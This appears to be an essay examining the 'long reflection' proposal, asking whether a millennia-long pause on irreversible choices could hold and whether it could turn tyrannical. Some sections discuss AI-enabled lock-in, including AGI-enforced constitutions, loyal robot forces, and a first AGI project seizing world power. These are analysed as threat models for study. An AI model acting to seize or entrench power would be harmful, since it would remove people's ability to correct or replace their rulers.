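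People would then first reduce the risk of extinction and collapse with measures they can revise, wherever such measures are strong enough. If only an irreversible measure would work, they would deliberate about it for as long as the danger allowed before taking it. Decisions that make nobody safer in the meantime, such as settling other star systems, would wait for the long reflection. Stocker's argument does not show that these decisions have to come early.

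This order is less reassuring than the original plan. It leaves some of the most important choices of values, especially those about AI, to people who have had little time to think and have most of the flaws on Dai's list. It also depends on an honest judgement of how much time the danger leaves for deliberation, and a government that wanted permanent powers would have a strong incentive to claim there was none.

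## What would have to be held back, and whether the restraint would last

The decisions Ord and MacAskill want to postpone can be postponed only if everyone able to make them is willing to wait, or if somebody stops those who are not. The difficulty of this depends first on what the pause covers, and the plan's critics and defenders have described very different pauses.

### Hanson's reading and Ord's

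Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read the plan in 2021 as a proposal to "somehow stop irreversible change" while people talked and thought for a very long time. He objected that irreversible change is part of ordinary life. Many small local choices in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided that whole cities should depend on cars, for example, but millions of families bought them, and employers, shops and builders moved to suit drivers. Reversing that now would require rebuilding the cities.

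Governments can reduce the danger from nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics by controlling a few unusual activities. Hanson argued that preventing ordinary irreversible change for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination, which "really would deserve the name 'world government'". He also feared that the pause might never end.

In the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied in 2026 that he and MacAskill would hold back only "radical technologies and choices". He called a ban on everything new, until someone had proved it safe or the reflection was over, "a straw man".

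The original texts mostly support Ord. In a passage of *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord wrote that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", and he compared the period to the Renaissance. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda and MacAskill's remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast also concern only momentous steps, such as spreading to the stars.

MacAskill's first interview fits less well. He told Wiblin and Harris that for tens of thousands of years people would not really try "to actually build civilization in one particular way". On its own, that sentence could reasonably suggest a general halt, since it might rule out a new economic system or a campaign to convert the world to one religion. But MacAskill was speaking off the cuff and may have meant only that civilisation should not commit to a single plan.

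Ord's summary of Hanson is also inexact. Hanson's main argument concerns change that is irreversible in practice, and it does not depend on anyone wanting to ban all new technology. He did also write of a pause that allowed only the changes that philosophical discussion required, which is close to the ban Ord describes. But he conceded that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" before especially important decisions, and Ord's pause is limited to a few areas. They still disagree about how long a pause could last, because Ord would ideally like thousands of years, and about whether a pause that long could stay limited to a few areas.

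### Whether a narrow pause can stay narrow

Ord's pause would let languages die out, religions spread and cities grow, so no government would have to stop them. Some of this change could even count as part of the reflection, which Ord expects to be untidy. On this point, Hanson's objection does not apply to the narrow reading.

Thousands of years of unplanned change would shape the people who finally choose. Suppose that 1% of the population shares a set of values, passes them on to its children, and outgrows everyone else by 10% in each generation. This group would become the majority after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, whether or not its values had any merit. Even if nobody broke the pause, the choice would then belong to people whose values had spread through a higher birth rate.

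Ord discussed a similar loss with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He imagined humanity following a bad path for millions of years when it could have turned back at any time. He would call this a failure to achieve our potential rather than an existential catastrophe, because it contains no irreversible moment. By his definitions, only good deliberation protects humanity from slow drift, since neither existential security nor the pause does. Hanson could reply that after a few centuries people can often turn back only in principle. Irreversibility comes in degrees, depending on how much effort and coordination it would take to undo a change. Depending on how strict the standard is, it could cover little more than extinction or much of what each generation does.

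Technical progress makes a narrow pause harder to maintain. Suppose nobody may build superintelligence but people may keep improving computers. If the cost of the forbidden project halved every ten years, a project that costs a trillion dollars today would cost about a billion after a century and about a million after two. At first only a few governments could break the pause, but later thousands of companies could, and eventually a great many individuals. The cost could not keep halving forever, but two centuries is only a fiftieth of a 10,000-year reflection.

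The authorities could respond by watching more people more closely, or by restricting the ingredients. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists ways to slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. One is an international agreement to build only a limited number of chips or power stations each year. He doubts that governments could enforce laws against improvements in software. Limits on chips and power would affect much of ordinary economic life, and if they lasted for millennia they would bring back much of what Hanson objected to.

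A radical change may also happen in small steps. Ord wants humanity to think hard before it redesigns human beings, but a treatment that prevents one inherited disease hardly looks like a redesign, and neither does the next. A drug for dementia might also slow ageing throughout the body, and few governments would deny it to patients for that reason. After several hundred such steps, people could be very different without anyone having made the decision that Ord wants to postpone.

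Somebody would therefore have to decide which steps are radical. One reader asked MichaelA how anyone could stop individuals or groups from acting on their own, short of a totalitarian world government. He answered that people could still do minor things, and things they were already very confident were good, but would have to hold back from actions "that we're not yet confident won't turn out to have been major, irreversible mistakes". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Ord's own rule, to delay most potentially existential technologies until people can be sure that the risk is low, is almost as demanding. The narrow pause therefore differs from the ban-until-proven-safe that Ord disowns mainly in covering fewer activities.

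A body applying such a rule would make mistakes in both directions. In the 1770s it would probably have approved the steam engine as a better way to pump water out of mines, and few inventions have changed the world more. A more cautious body might stop harmless work for centuries. Either way, its decisions would be worth a lot of money to someone, so companies and governments would try hard to influence them.

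Ord is right that his plan does not require stopping all irreversible change. But to prevent even a few irreversible steps for thousands of years, people might have to control many of the ordinary steps that lead to them, so Hanson's objection gets stronger the longer the pause lasts.

### Why somebody might go first

Even a pause on a single act could fail if someone stood to gain by breaking it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker supposes that the first group to explore the galaxy would win a prize it valued more than the safer future it would get by waiting, so going would be selfishly rational. He compares this to the Allies in the Second World War, who may have been rational to build nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could, despite the danger to humanity. He adds that the more likely someone is to break the pause, the less everyone else can expect to gain by waiting,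 which makes breaking it more attractive. If everyone knew this, he argues, they would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

The argument is easier to examine as a game, with invented numbers. Suppose that each power able to settle the galaxy values its share of the future after a completed reflection at 100. The first power to break the pause gets 150 if it succeeds, and a power that waits while another succeeds gets 0. If the others detect a breach in time, they stop it and punish the culprit, who ends up with −50. Let d be the chance that they manage this, and let p be the chance that another power will successfully break the pause if this one waits. Then

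value of waiting = 100 × (1 − p)

value of breaking the pause = 150 × (1 − d) − 50 × d = 150 − 200d

| Chance that others stop a breach (d) | Value of breaking the pause | When a selfish power waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | Never |
| 40% | 70 | If it puts the chance of another breach below 30% |
| 60% | 30 | If it puts the chance of another breach below 70% |
| 80% | −10 | Always |

Stocker's spiral appears when d is 40% or 60%. At 40%, powers that trust one another will all wait, and their trust will be justified. If a rumour then raises their estimate of the chance of a breach from 10% to 35%, each does better by going first, although nothing else has changed. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted away by a hare.

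Stocker's conclusion that the chance of success would be zero is therefore too strong. It follows when d is zero, because a power then gains by breaking the pause even if it is sure that all the others will wait. When d is 80%, the powers do not need to trust one another.

The reward of 100 for waiting is a weaker point in the game, because nobody alive at the start of a 10,000-year reflection would receive it. Stocker asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to sacrifice their own interests for people more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He suggests that people might have to live long enough for most of them to see the end, but points out that the reflection itself should decide whether to extend lives that far. Even the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom imagines might not be enough, since it would take about seven consecutive lives to cover 10,000 years.

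Short lives also make some projects less tempting. A ruler who launched ships towards other stars would probably die before the settlers had built much. Superintelligence is more tempting because it could bring benefits within a few years and might lengthen the ruler's life.

MacAskill proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the gains. He writes in Forethought's essay that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Most people would agree, because they would have little use for the last fifth. But for someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, the two offers are worth the same. Such people would need a larger guaranteed share to prefer it to the gamble, and they are also the people who would most want to settle other galaxies.

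He is fairly hopeful about detection too. If the United States or China suddenly sped up its AI development, he thinks spies and hackers would make it very hard to hide this from the other. Each country could then respond in kind, making this a repeated game, in which cooperation is much easier to achieve. He also expects most leaders to want to avoid very rapid change, since they already hold power and would have a lot to lose.

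The threat of retaliation works well while countries are still building power stations or data centres, because each move is small and the other side can answer it. It works much less well for the last step, because a country that had already built a superintelligence, or sent ships to thousands of stars, might be impossible to punish. The others would have to catch it while it was still preparing.

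Some people might break the pause for unselfish reasons, such as a sincere belief that humanity had reflected enough or that a rival was about to do something terrible. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would act is about 63%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Greater wisdom would reduce the risk, but every group able to break the pause would need it.

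Ord accepts that what happens in practice may differ greatly from his plan, which describes what humanity would do if it could act as one. He told Wiblin and colleagues that few people now fight over visions of the ideal future, but that they may fight fiercely once they realise they can achieve them. He hopes for a quiet period before that, in which people can talk carefully. He doubts that politics would handle dangers more abstract than climate change well, because climate negotiations have been long and governments keep telling one another to go first.

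### How rare a breach would have to be

Suppose people want a 90% chance that the restraint will last for 10,000 years. If b is the chance in any year that somebody successfully breaks it, and b never changes, then

(1 − b)^10,000 = 0.9

so b is about 0.0000105, or 1 in 95,000. This covers everyone in the world, so each group that could break the restraint has to be far more reliable still. The last column of the table assumes 200 such groups, roughly the number of states today, all acting independently.

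| Length of the restraint | Highest yearly chance of a breach by anyone | Highest yearly chance for each of 200 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 19 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.9 billion |

If cheaper technology gave a million people the means to break the restraint, each person's chance of doing so in any year could be no more than about 1 in 95 billion for the restraint to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the yearly chance for the whole world were 1 in 1,000, the restraint would be slightly more likely than not to fail within 700 years, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000.

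These figures cover only successful breaches. If someone tried to break the restraint once a century, the authorities would have to stop all but about 1 attempt in 950. The risk could also vary over time. For example, the first century could carry a 5% risk if the other 99 centuries together carried no more than about 5%.

MichaelA thinks preventing breaches is roughly the same problem as keeping existential risk low enough for the whole reflection. He doesn't believe anyone has a detailed solution, but he expects a world that reached the long reflection would already have found some good answers, because it would have needed them to survive. This hope is reasonable for weapons and dangerous AI but less convincing for space settlement, because a ship that leaves for another star need not threaten anyone at home, so a world could become safe without learning how to stop such ships.

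### What past restraint achieved

The best-known breach of a modern ban was the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and helped to administer it, but at about the same time it expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

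In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

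The convention has no inspection system, so the Soviet government ran little risk that anyone would find proof, and d in the game above was close to zero. Wiblin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The convention's failure to catch the Soviet Union is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded treaty with inspectors could do. The convention also achieved something, since no government today openly claims to have biological weapons.

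A ban can even make what it forbids more attractive. According to Wiblin and colleagues, an earlier treaty against biological weapons directly inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, in which Japanese forces used bubonic plague against China. The programme's founders reasoned that weapons Western powers felt the need to outlaw must be especially good to have. A pause that marked a few acts as too important for anyone to take might likewise make those acts more attractive to an ambitious ruler.

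Other restraints have failed by accident or through one person's decision. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a badly maintained pipe at a high-security British laboratory and caused an outbreak. The government renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later. A developer of permitted AI tools might also build superintelligence by accident. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited, although most scientists in the field thought nobody should attempt this yet. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the twins had been born.

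Some restraints have lasted longer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine countries now have them. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, may be the closest parallel to the pause. It leaves existing territorial claims unresolved and bars countries from making new ones while it is in force. A later agreement banned mining. But Antarctica is cold, remote and expensive to exploit, so the treaty's members have given up little so far.

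For more than 200 years, the rulers of Japan banned most foreign trade and forbade their subjects to travel abroad. They could enforce these rules at home but not on other countries, and the policy collapsed soon after American warships arrived in 1853. A worldwide pause would have no outsiders to overturn it, at least until people left Earth.

Cases like these can show how restraint fails, but not that it would last for 10,000 years. As with existential risk, a short record without failures is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear attack are compatible with a yearly chance of 3.6%, more than 3,000 times the 1 in 95,000 that the pause would require. Confirming the lower rate from experience alone would take about 285,000 years without a breach. People would also have to know that no breach had occurred, and outsiders could not be sure of that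 for most of the time the Soviet programme ran.

The record does not prove that very long restraint is impossible either, because none of these institutions had the surveillance, wealth or shared purpose that MacAskill and Ord imagine for a world that has reached existential security. History supports the more modest advice to detect preparations early, expect accidents, and avoid relying on punishment after an irreversible act.

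### One ship beyond recall

Space settlement would test the restraint most severely, because one successful launch might be impossible to reverse. Suppose a ship leaves at half the speed of light and a pursuer sets out ten years later at 60% of the speed of light. The pursuer would need 50 years to catch up, by which time both ships would be 30 light years away. If the first ship were heading for a star less than 30 light years away, it would arrive before the pursuer could stop it. If both ships had the same top speed, the pursuer would never catch up. A radio message ordering the settlers home could reach them, but they could ignore it.

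A head start could be very valuable. All the ships would set out from the same part of space, so a group that launched in every direction a year early would arrive first everywhere, unless someone overtook it. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a star system may be easier to defend than to conquer, the group might keep everything it reached. News of such a launch would also give every other capable group a strong reason to send its own ships, so one breach could end the pause for everyone.

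For now, the energy a starship needs makes a secret launch very difficult. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine months. But a one-kilogram probe would need only a millionth as much, about what a large power station produces in five days. If engineers learned to build a probe that small that could construct a settlement on arrival, a company or a wealthy person might be able to launch one. The energy available could also grow enormously, since the Sun gives out about a billion times as much as reaches the Earth.

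The main existing law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory and makes governments responsible for supervising what their companies do in space. But any member can leave with a year's notice. MacAskill notes in Forethought's essay that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States is very permissive about private extraction.

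He suggests several ways to go further. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain resources, require approval from many countries before anyone uses them, or begin with non-binding agreements and shared norms. Some rules could take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He also proposes adding a clause to new laws or treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only if others could verify that its purpose was scientific.

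MacAskill thinks negotiators might accept a clause like this without much resistance. Governments do not seriously discuss the subject, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. An early clause could shape what people later regard as normal. However, if the rule passes easily because nobody cares about it, governments may abandon it just as easily once expansion matters to them. The scientific exception would also be hard to police, because a machine that could build an observatory at another star might be able to build a settlement too.

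He also recommends that major new laws expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. He thinks this would suit decisions about space resources especially well, because nobody yet knows what the right rules are. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years, members started to negotiate a permanent arrangement, which took effect four years later.

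Temporary agreements are easier to sign and correct, but they are poorly suited to a very long pause. A treaty that expired every 20 years would need 500 renewals in 10,000 years. For a 90% chance that all of them succeeded, each could have no more than about a 1 in 4,700 chance of failing. A short lapse might do no harm if nobody was ready to leave, but a group with a ship already built could plan its launch for the day the treaty expired.

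The pause might also have to restrict settlement within the solar system. In a passage quoted by MichaelA, Ord says that humanity could take even longer to decide about settling other galaxies, since the journey would take millions of years. People could meanwhile settle the solar system without committing anyone to a distant future. But a radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, and inspectors could take years. A rich settlement there would have the privacy and perhaps the energy to prepare a launch, so the governments enforcing the pause would have to station inspectors in every such settlement or keep people out of the outer solar system.

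## Whether the pause could become tyrannical or permanent

Stopping a rich settlement near Neptune from launching a starship would require inspectors with access to its factories and power stations, and somebody with the power to overrule the settlers. A government with that much power over everyone might become impossible to remove, but a much weaker one might fail to stop the ship. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that the pause would need authoritarian institutions because it must stop people from acting in their own rational self-interest. If so, humanity would have chosen its form of government before it began to reflect on that choice.

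The length of the pause makes this problem worse. For the chance that its guardians become a tyranny nobody can remove to stay at 10% over 10,000 years, it would have to be about 0.1% per century. The guardians would also have to keep the chance that anyone else breaks the pause just as low for the whole period.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill faces a version of this problem in *What We Owe the Future*, where he describes the long reflection as an ideal worth spending many centuries on. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson 2022) quotes the passage. MacAskill says that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the lock-in paradox. He argues that leaving everything alone would not keep the future open, because cultures compete, and the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals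 would eventually suppress all the others. The paradox resembles Karl Popper's point that a society which tolerates every intolerant movement may end up with no tolerance at all.

His answer is to lock in the conditions that let people change their minds, but not the conclusions they reach. He wants reason, reflection and empathy to decide which moral views spread, and he would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he also supports free speech, "fairly free migration" and charter cities, which have their own laws and can try out new institutions. A reviewer in Prospect thinks he is broadly right, because a society that protects competition between opinions does not have to rely entirely on the ones it holds now.

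MacAskill would also stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest. That might take international rules against any country becoming too populous, which he compares to the laws that stop one company from dominating a market. Keeping the future open to many cultures could therefore require a lot of power. Somebody would have to turn people away if free migration filled a popular country to its limit, or limit births if the country grew that way instead. The comparison with competition law is loose, since American law lets a company keep a monopoly won by making a better product.

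Hanson distinguishes two ways in which values might stop changing. One power could take over the world and forbid change, or competition among many groups could gradually select the most successful values. MacAskill wants a central authority strong enough to limit this competition, but Hanson thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger that such an authority might itself take over. Hanson expects values to converge much faster if central organisations regulate competition than if nobody does, though he grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

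Hanson's objection is much stronger against some of MacAskill's measures than others. Free speech mainly requires governments to leave people alone, whereas a limit on national populations requires someone who can overrule governments. MacAskill says little about who that would be. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the political philosopher Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse.

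In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill gives another reason to want a firm guarantee that nobody will lock in their own values. If everyone could be sure of this, he argues, they would feel less pressure to get there first and would be less likely to neglect safety or use military force to stay ahead. But people will believe the guarantee only if someone has the power to enforce it and they trust that person not to break it.

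### How a temporary regime could last

Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection could last forever even without a tyrant. He argued that people who grew up in a static world of debate about values would get used to it, and that many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end.

A reader replied in an online discussion that Hanson underrates how much people already like things to stay as they are. Most of human history was extremely static compared with the last two centuries, and large political movements exist to slow or reverse change. The reader meant this as a defence of the reflection, since it would not have to change human attitudes very much. But that preference also makes people more likely to be content never to end the reflection. Ord's narrower pause would weaken Hanson's argument,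 because most of life would go on changing and people would have less reason to fear change in general, though they might still come to regard the few forbidden acts as unthinkable. Stocker wonders whether people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

The effect of a veto depends on how long opposition lasts. Suppose 20 groups must all agree before the pause can end, they vote every 25 years, and each has an 80% chance of voting to end it. They would all agree in about 1.2% of votes. If each vote were independent of earlier ones, the pause would still have a 99% chance of ending within 400 votes, or 10,000 years. But groups tend to keep their views. One group that opposed ending the pause on principle, and raised its children to do the same, could block all 400 votes.

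The officials who ran the pause would have their own reasons to prolong it. They would know more than anyone else about whether it was safe to stop the pause, and they would lose their jobs and influence if it ended. Even sincere officials might prolong it, because they are more likely to be blamed for a disaster after ending it too early than for extending it by another century.

A deliberate seizure of power could also start small. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how the leaders of a world government might at first secure their position for only ten years, then use those years to secure the next 20, use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they would have about a 35% chance of ruling for 10,000 years, because that takes only ten periods. If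 they had a 10% chance of losing power every decade, they would have almost no chance of ruling that long. Ord's calculation for existential security works the same way, because a tyranny, like a civilisation, can last if its risk of ending keeps falling.

A long reflection might even produce lock-in without anyone planning it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes people who are not ready to fix their values but make society stable in other ways while they think. Over hundreds of years they grow more confident, until they are very unlikely ever to move far from their views. There may be no particular moment at which lock-in happens. According to the paper, this could describe all of humanity deliberating in a long reflection, but it could also happen when a small group holds power. The people involved may find it hard to tell which case they are in, because growing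 agreement could mean that the arguments are good or that nobody powerful hears the objections.

### Why advanced AI could remove the usual ends of tyranny

Past regimes have ended for several reasons, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that each of these reasons could disappear. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human.

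Foreign powers have brought down many governments, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. Even without AI, a worldwide regime would have no outsiders to invade it or show its citizens another way to live.

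Regimes also change when rulers die and their successors want something else, but medicine might end ageing, and AI systems do not age. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or police refused to defend them, or joined a coup. Robots loyal to a government's goals would do neither. New technology has often helped new groups and ideas spread, as printing helped Protestantism, but this could stop once people had invented everything important. The pause would weaken this source of change much earlier, because it would hold back the most disruptive inventions.

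MacAskill describes how a ruling power could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The ruling power would train the AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would then build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, and keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As later systems learned and changed, it could restart the original AGI to check whether they still served the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means.

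Such a regime might not look oppressive. MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be artificial, and their makers to choose what those minds want. A dictator who had designed citizens to approve of the government would not need to watch them. Visitors would find no secret police or unhappy people, and an opinion poll would show overwhelming support.

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could protect itself with fairly limited surveillance. It would need to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, from founding a rival of similar strength, and from leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space. Existential security requires controlling those weapons, and the pause requires preventing those departures, so whoever enforced both would start with much of what a permanent tyranny needs.

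Holding back superintelligence, as Ord proposes, would not remove this danger. Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AI would be enough for lock-in, and weaker AI or some combination of other technologies might be too. If superintelligence came first, the guardians might take power before anyone had agreed on how to control them. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If AI then improved very quickly, the project might build an army, disarm other countries and take control of resources in space. The project would then decide whether to give any of that power back, and so whether humanity had a long reflection.

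All of these writers have doubts. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a lasting regime is feasible, and only if people learn to make AI pursue the goals they intend. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime that feared change could halt progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years unless aliens interfere, but they cannot rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. They also report conflicting evidence on how much a ruler's death matters. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, while Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists lock-in among the weakest parts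 of his case for the importance of this century and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

MacAskill is not confident that such a regime will arise, and he notes that a dictator might choose to reflect or to give up power. He and Hadshar say they hold their conclusions weakly. They also consider the possibility that AI advances slowly, competitors catch up, and present governments cope.

Hanson is more sceptical, because he does not think that an institution's values stay the same just because it lasts. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not die either, but people keep changing it and it still decays. Finnveden and colleagues could answer that no firm can restore its staff to their state on its opening day, whereas an institution built from AI could do this as often as needed. Hanson's scepticism is also hard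 to reconcile with his fear of an endless pause, since the institutions that run the pause should decay too. He might reply that firms and nations change largely because they have competitors, and that a worldwide pause would have none.

### The people in between

Stocker's doubt that 500 generations would sacrifice their interests for distant successors is also moral. He quotes Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote about the failed revolutions of 1848. Herzen asked his readers whether they wanted living people to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up buildings, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Herzen thought an infinitely remote goal was a deception, and that people who work for progress should at least get a wage or some pleasure from the work.

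Herzen's complaint applies best to people who labour for the future and get nothing themselves, whereas most people in the pause would get something in return. Existential security would protect them as well as their descendants, and on Ord's reading they could still grow richer, cure many diseases and take part in the reflection. But some people would lose far more than others. Someone content to stay on Earth would lose almost nothing, while someone who needed a forbidden treatment might lose decades of life.

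At any point, the only good reason to continue the pause would be what another century of reflection might still achieve. After 8,000 years, however, people might feel that stopping would waste the sacrifices of the 400 generations before them. Those sacrifices would be in the past whatever people decided, so they would be no reason to continue.

The founders of the pause could ask only living people for their consent. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without authority from living or future people. Any decision on this scale would have the same defect. Settling the stars tomorrow, for example, would bind future generations at least as tightly without their consent. Nobody consents in advance to the constitution they are born under, but people can judge it partly by whether they can change it. Each generation would have something like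 consent if it could review the pause and end it, although anyone outvoted would still live under rules they had rejected.

Schliesser suggests a different standard, taken from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that our basic interest is in not having to serve ends we find repugnant, more than in being able to choose our own. A pause does fairly well by this standard, because it mostly tells people what not to do. Most people who dislike the rule against leaving for other stars could obey it without acting against their conscience. But a believer who thinks God commands humanity to fill the universe could not, and a doctor who thinks it wicked to withhold a cure for ageing would have the same problem with a ban on that cure.

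Schliesser also warns that MacAskill underestimates how deeply people disagree. He thinks real pluralism has to tolerate people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk as well as the curious, exploratory people MacAskill hopes for. He expects people who feel that nobody has considered their views to respond with indignation, political resistance and worse. If he is right, a pause without broad support would meet more resistance, which the guardians could use to justify taking more power.

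### Safeguards for the pause

The simplest protection is to give the guardians narrow powers. If they may stop only starships and a handful of dangerous technologies, they have no reason to control schools or newspapers, and everyone can see when they exceed their powers. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But cheaper technology would make the pause easier to break, which would push the guardians towards wider powers. Narrow rules therefore protect against tyranny mainly while breaking the pause remains difficult and expensive.

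Dividing power could reduce the risks of both tyranny and inaction. Suppose that a single guardian has a 10% chance per century of turning tyrannical, and a 10% chance of failing to stop a serious breach. If five separate bodies with the same faults replaced it, and any three had to agree before acting, the chance that three or more would turn tyrannical in the same century would be about 0.9%. The chance that too few would respond to a breach would be the same. Even so, over 10,000 years, the chance of a tyrannical majority in at least one century would be 58%. These figures also assume that the bodies fail independently. If all five used AI from the same developer, one hidden flaw could corrupt them together.

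MacAskill and Hadshar propose a division of this kind for the first AGI project. They would rather have several governments in charge than one government or a company, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. They would limit control to a coalition of democracies, partly because they doubt the United States would accept a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

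One proposal is to fix each country's share of the votes, so that no country can take control by rapidly creating digital citizens or raising children from artificial wombs. Its proponents accept that fixed shares could become very unfair over time. If one country's population grew just 0.1% a year faster than another's, after 10,000 years its size relative to the other would be about 22,000 times what it was at the start, but its share of the votes would be the same. Someone would therefore need the power to revise the shares, and could abuse it.

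MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. They think people will design a better government with more time and help from advanced AI. A fixed term makes it obvious when rulers overstay, but the rulers may be able to remove it. China's legislature abolished the president's two-term limit in 2018. If MacAskill is right about lock-in escape velocity, one ten-year term could be long enough for a government to prevent any real renegotiation.

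AI might make the limit harder to evade. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building all their military and police AI to obey it, if each could check the other's systems. He adds that such treaties need not be permanent. The founders of the pause could similarly build the guardians' robots to stop obeying the guardians when their term ended. But the AI would enforce the founders' mistakes just as reliably, and someone would have to check that nobody had tampered with it.

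Rights of exit and dissent would give people some protection without much risk to the pause. Someone who moves to another country or publishes an argument against the pause has not broken it. If millions of people moved from one society to another, that would also be evidence of which was better to live in. But exit only protects people who have somewhere to go. People could escape a bad national government by moving abroad, but they could not escape a worldwide guardian, because the pause would forbid them to leave for other stars. Dissent would then matter more, and it would be easier to suppress. The guardian could call its critics conspirators, or influence how the next generation of minds was designed.

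The founders would also have to decide what happens when people cannot agree on whether to continue. If the pause lapsed unless people renewed it, a single failed vote could end it too soon. If it continued unless a large majority ended it, Hanson's small group could keep it going for ever. One compromise would be to lower the required majority over time. Ending the pause might take 90% of votes in the first thousand years, 80% in the next thousand and so on, until a simple majority was enough after 4,000 years. A small minority could still delay the end for a very long time, but not for ever.

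A simple majority might be wrong. The founders could limit the damage by requiring a separate decision before anyone altered human nature or sent out settlers, even after a vote to end the pause and dissolve the worldwide guardian. But once the guardian was gone, there might be nobody able to enforce that requirement.

### How bad an endless pause would be

Even a pause that was never lifted would not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution which halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. If the pause let people settle the solar system, they could survive longer but would still depend on a single star.

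By Ord's definitions, an endless pause would be an existential catastrophe only if people were unable to end it. If the guardians made ending it impossible, the pause could become the permanent dystopia that existential security was supposed to prevent.

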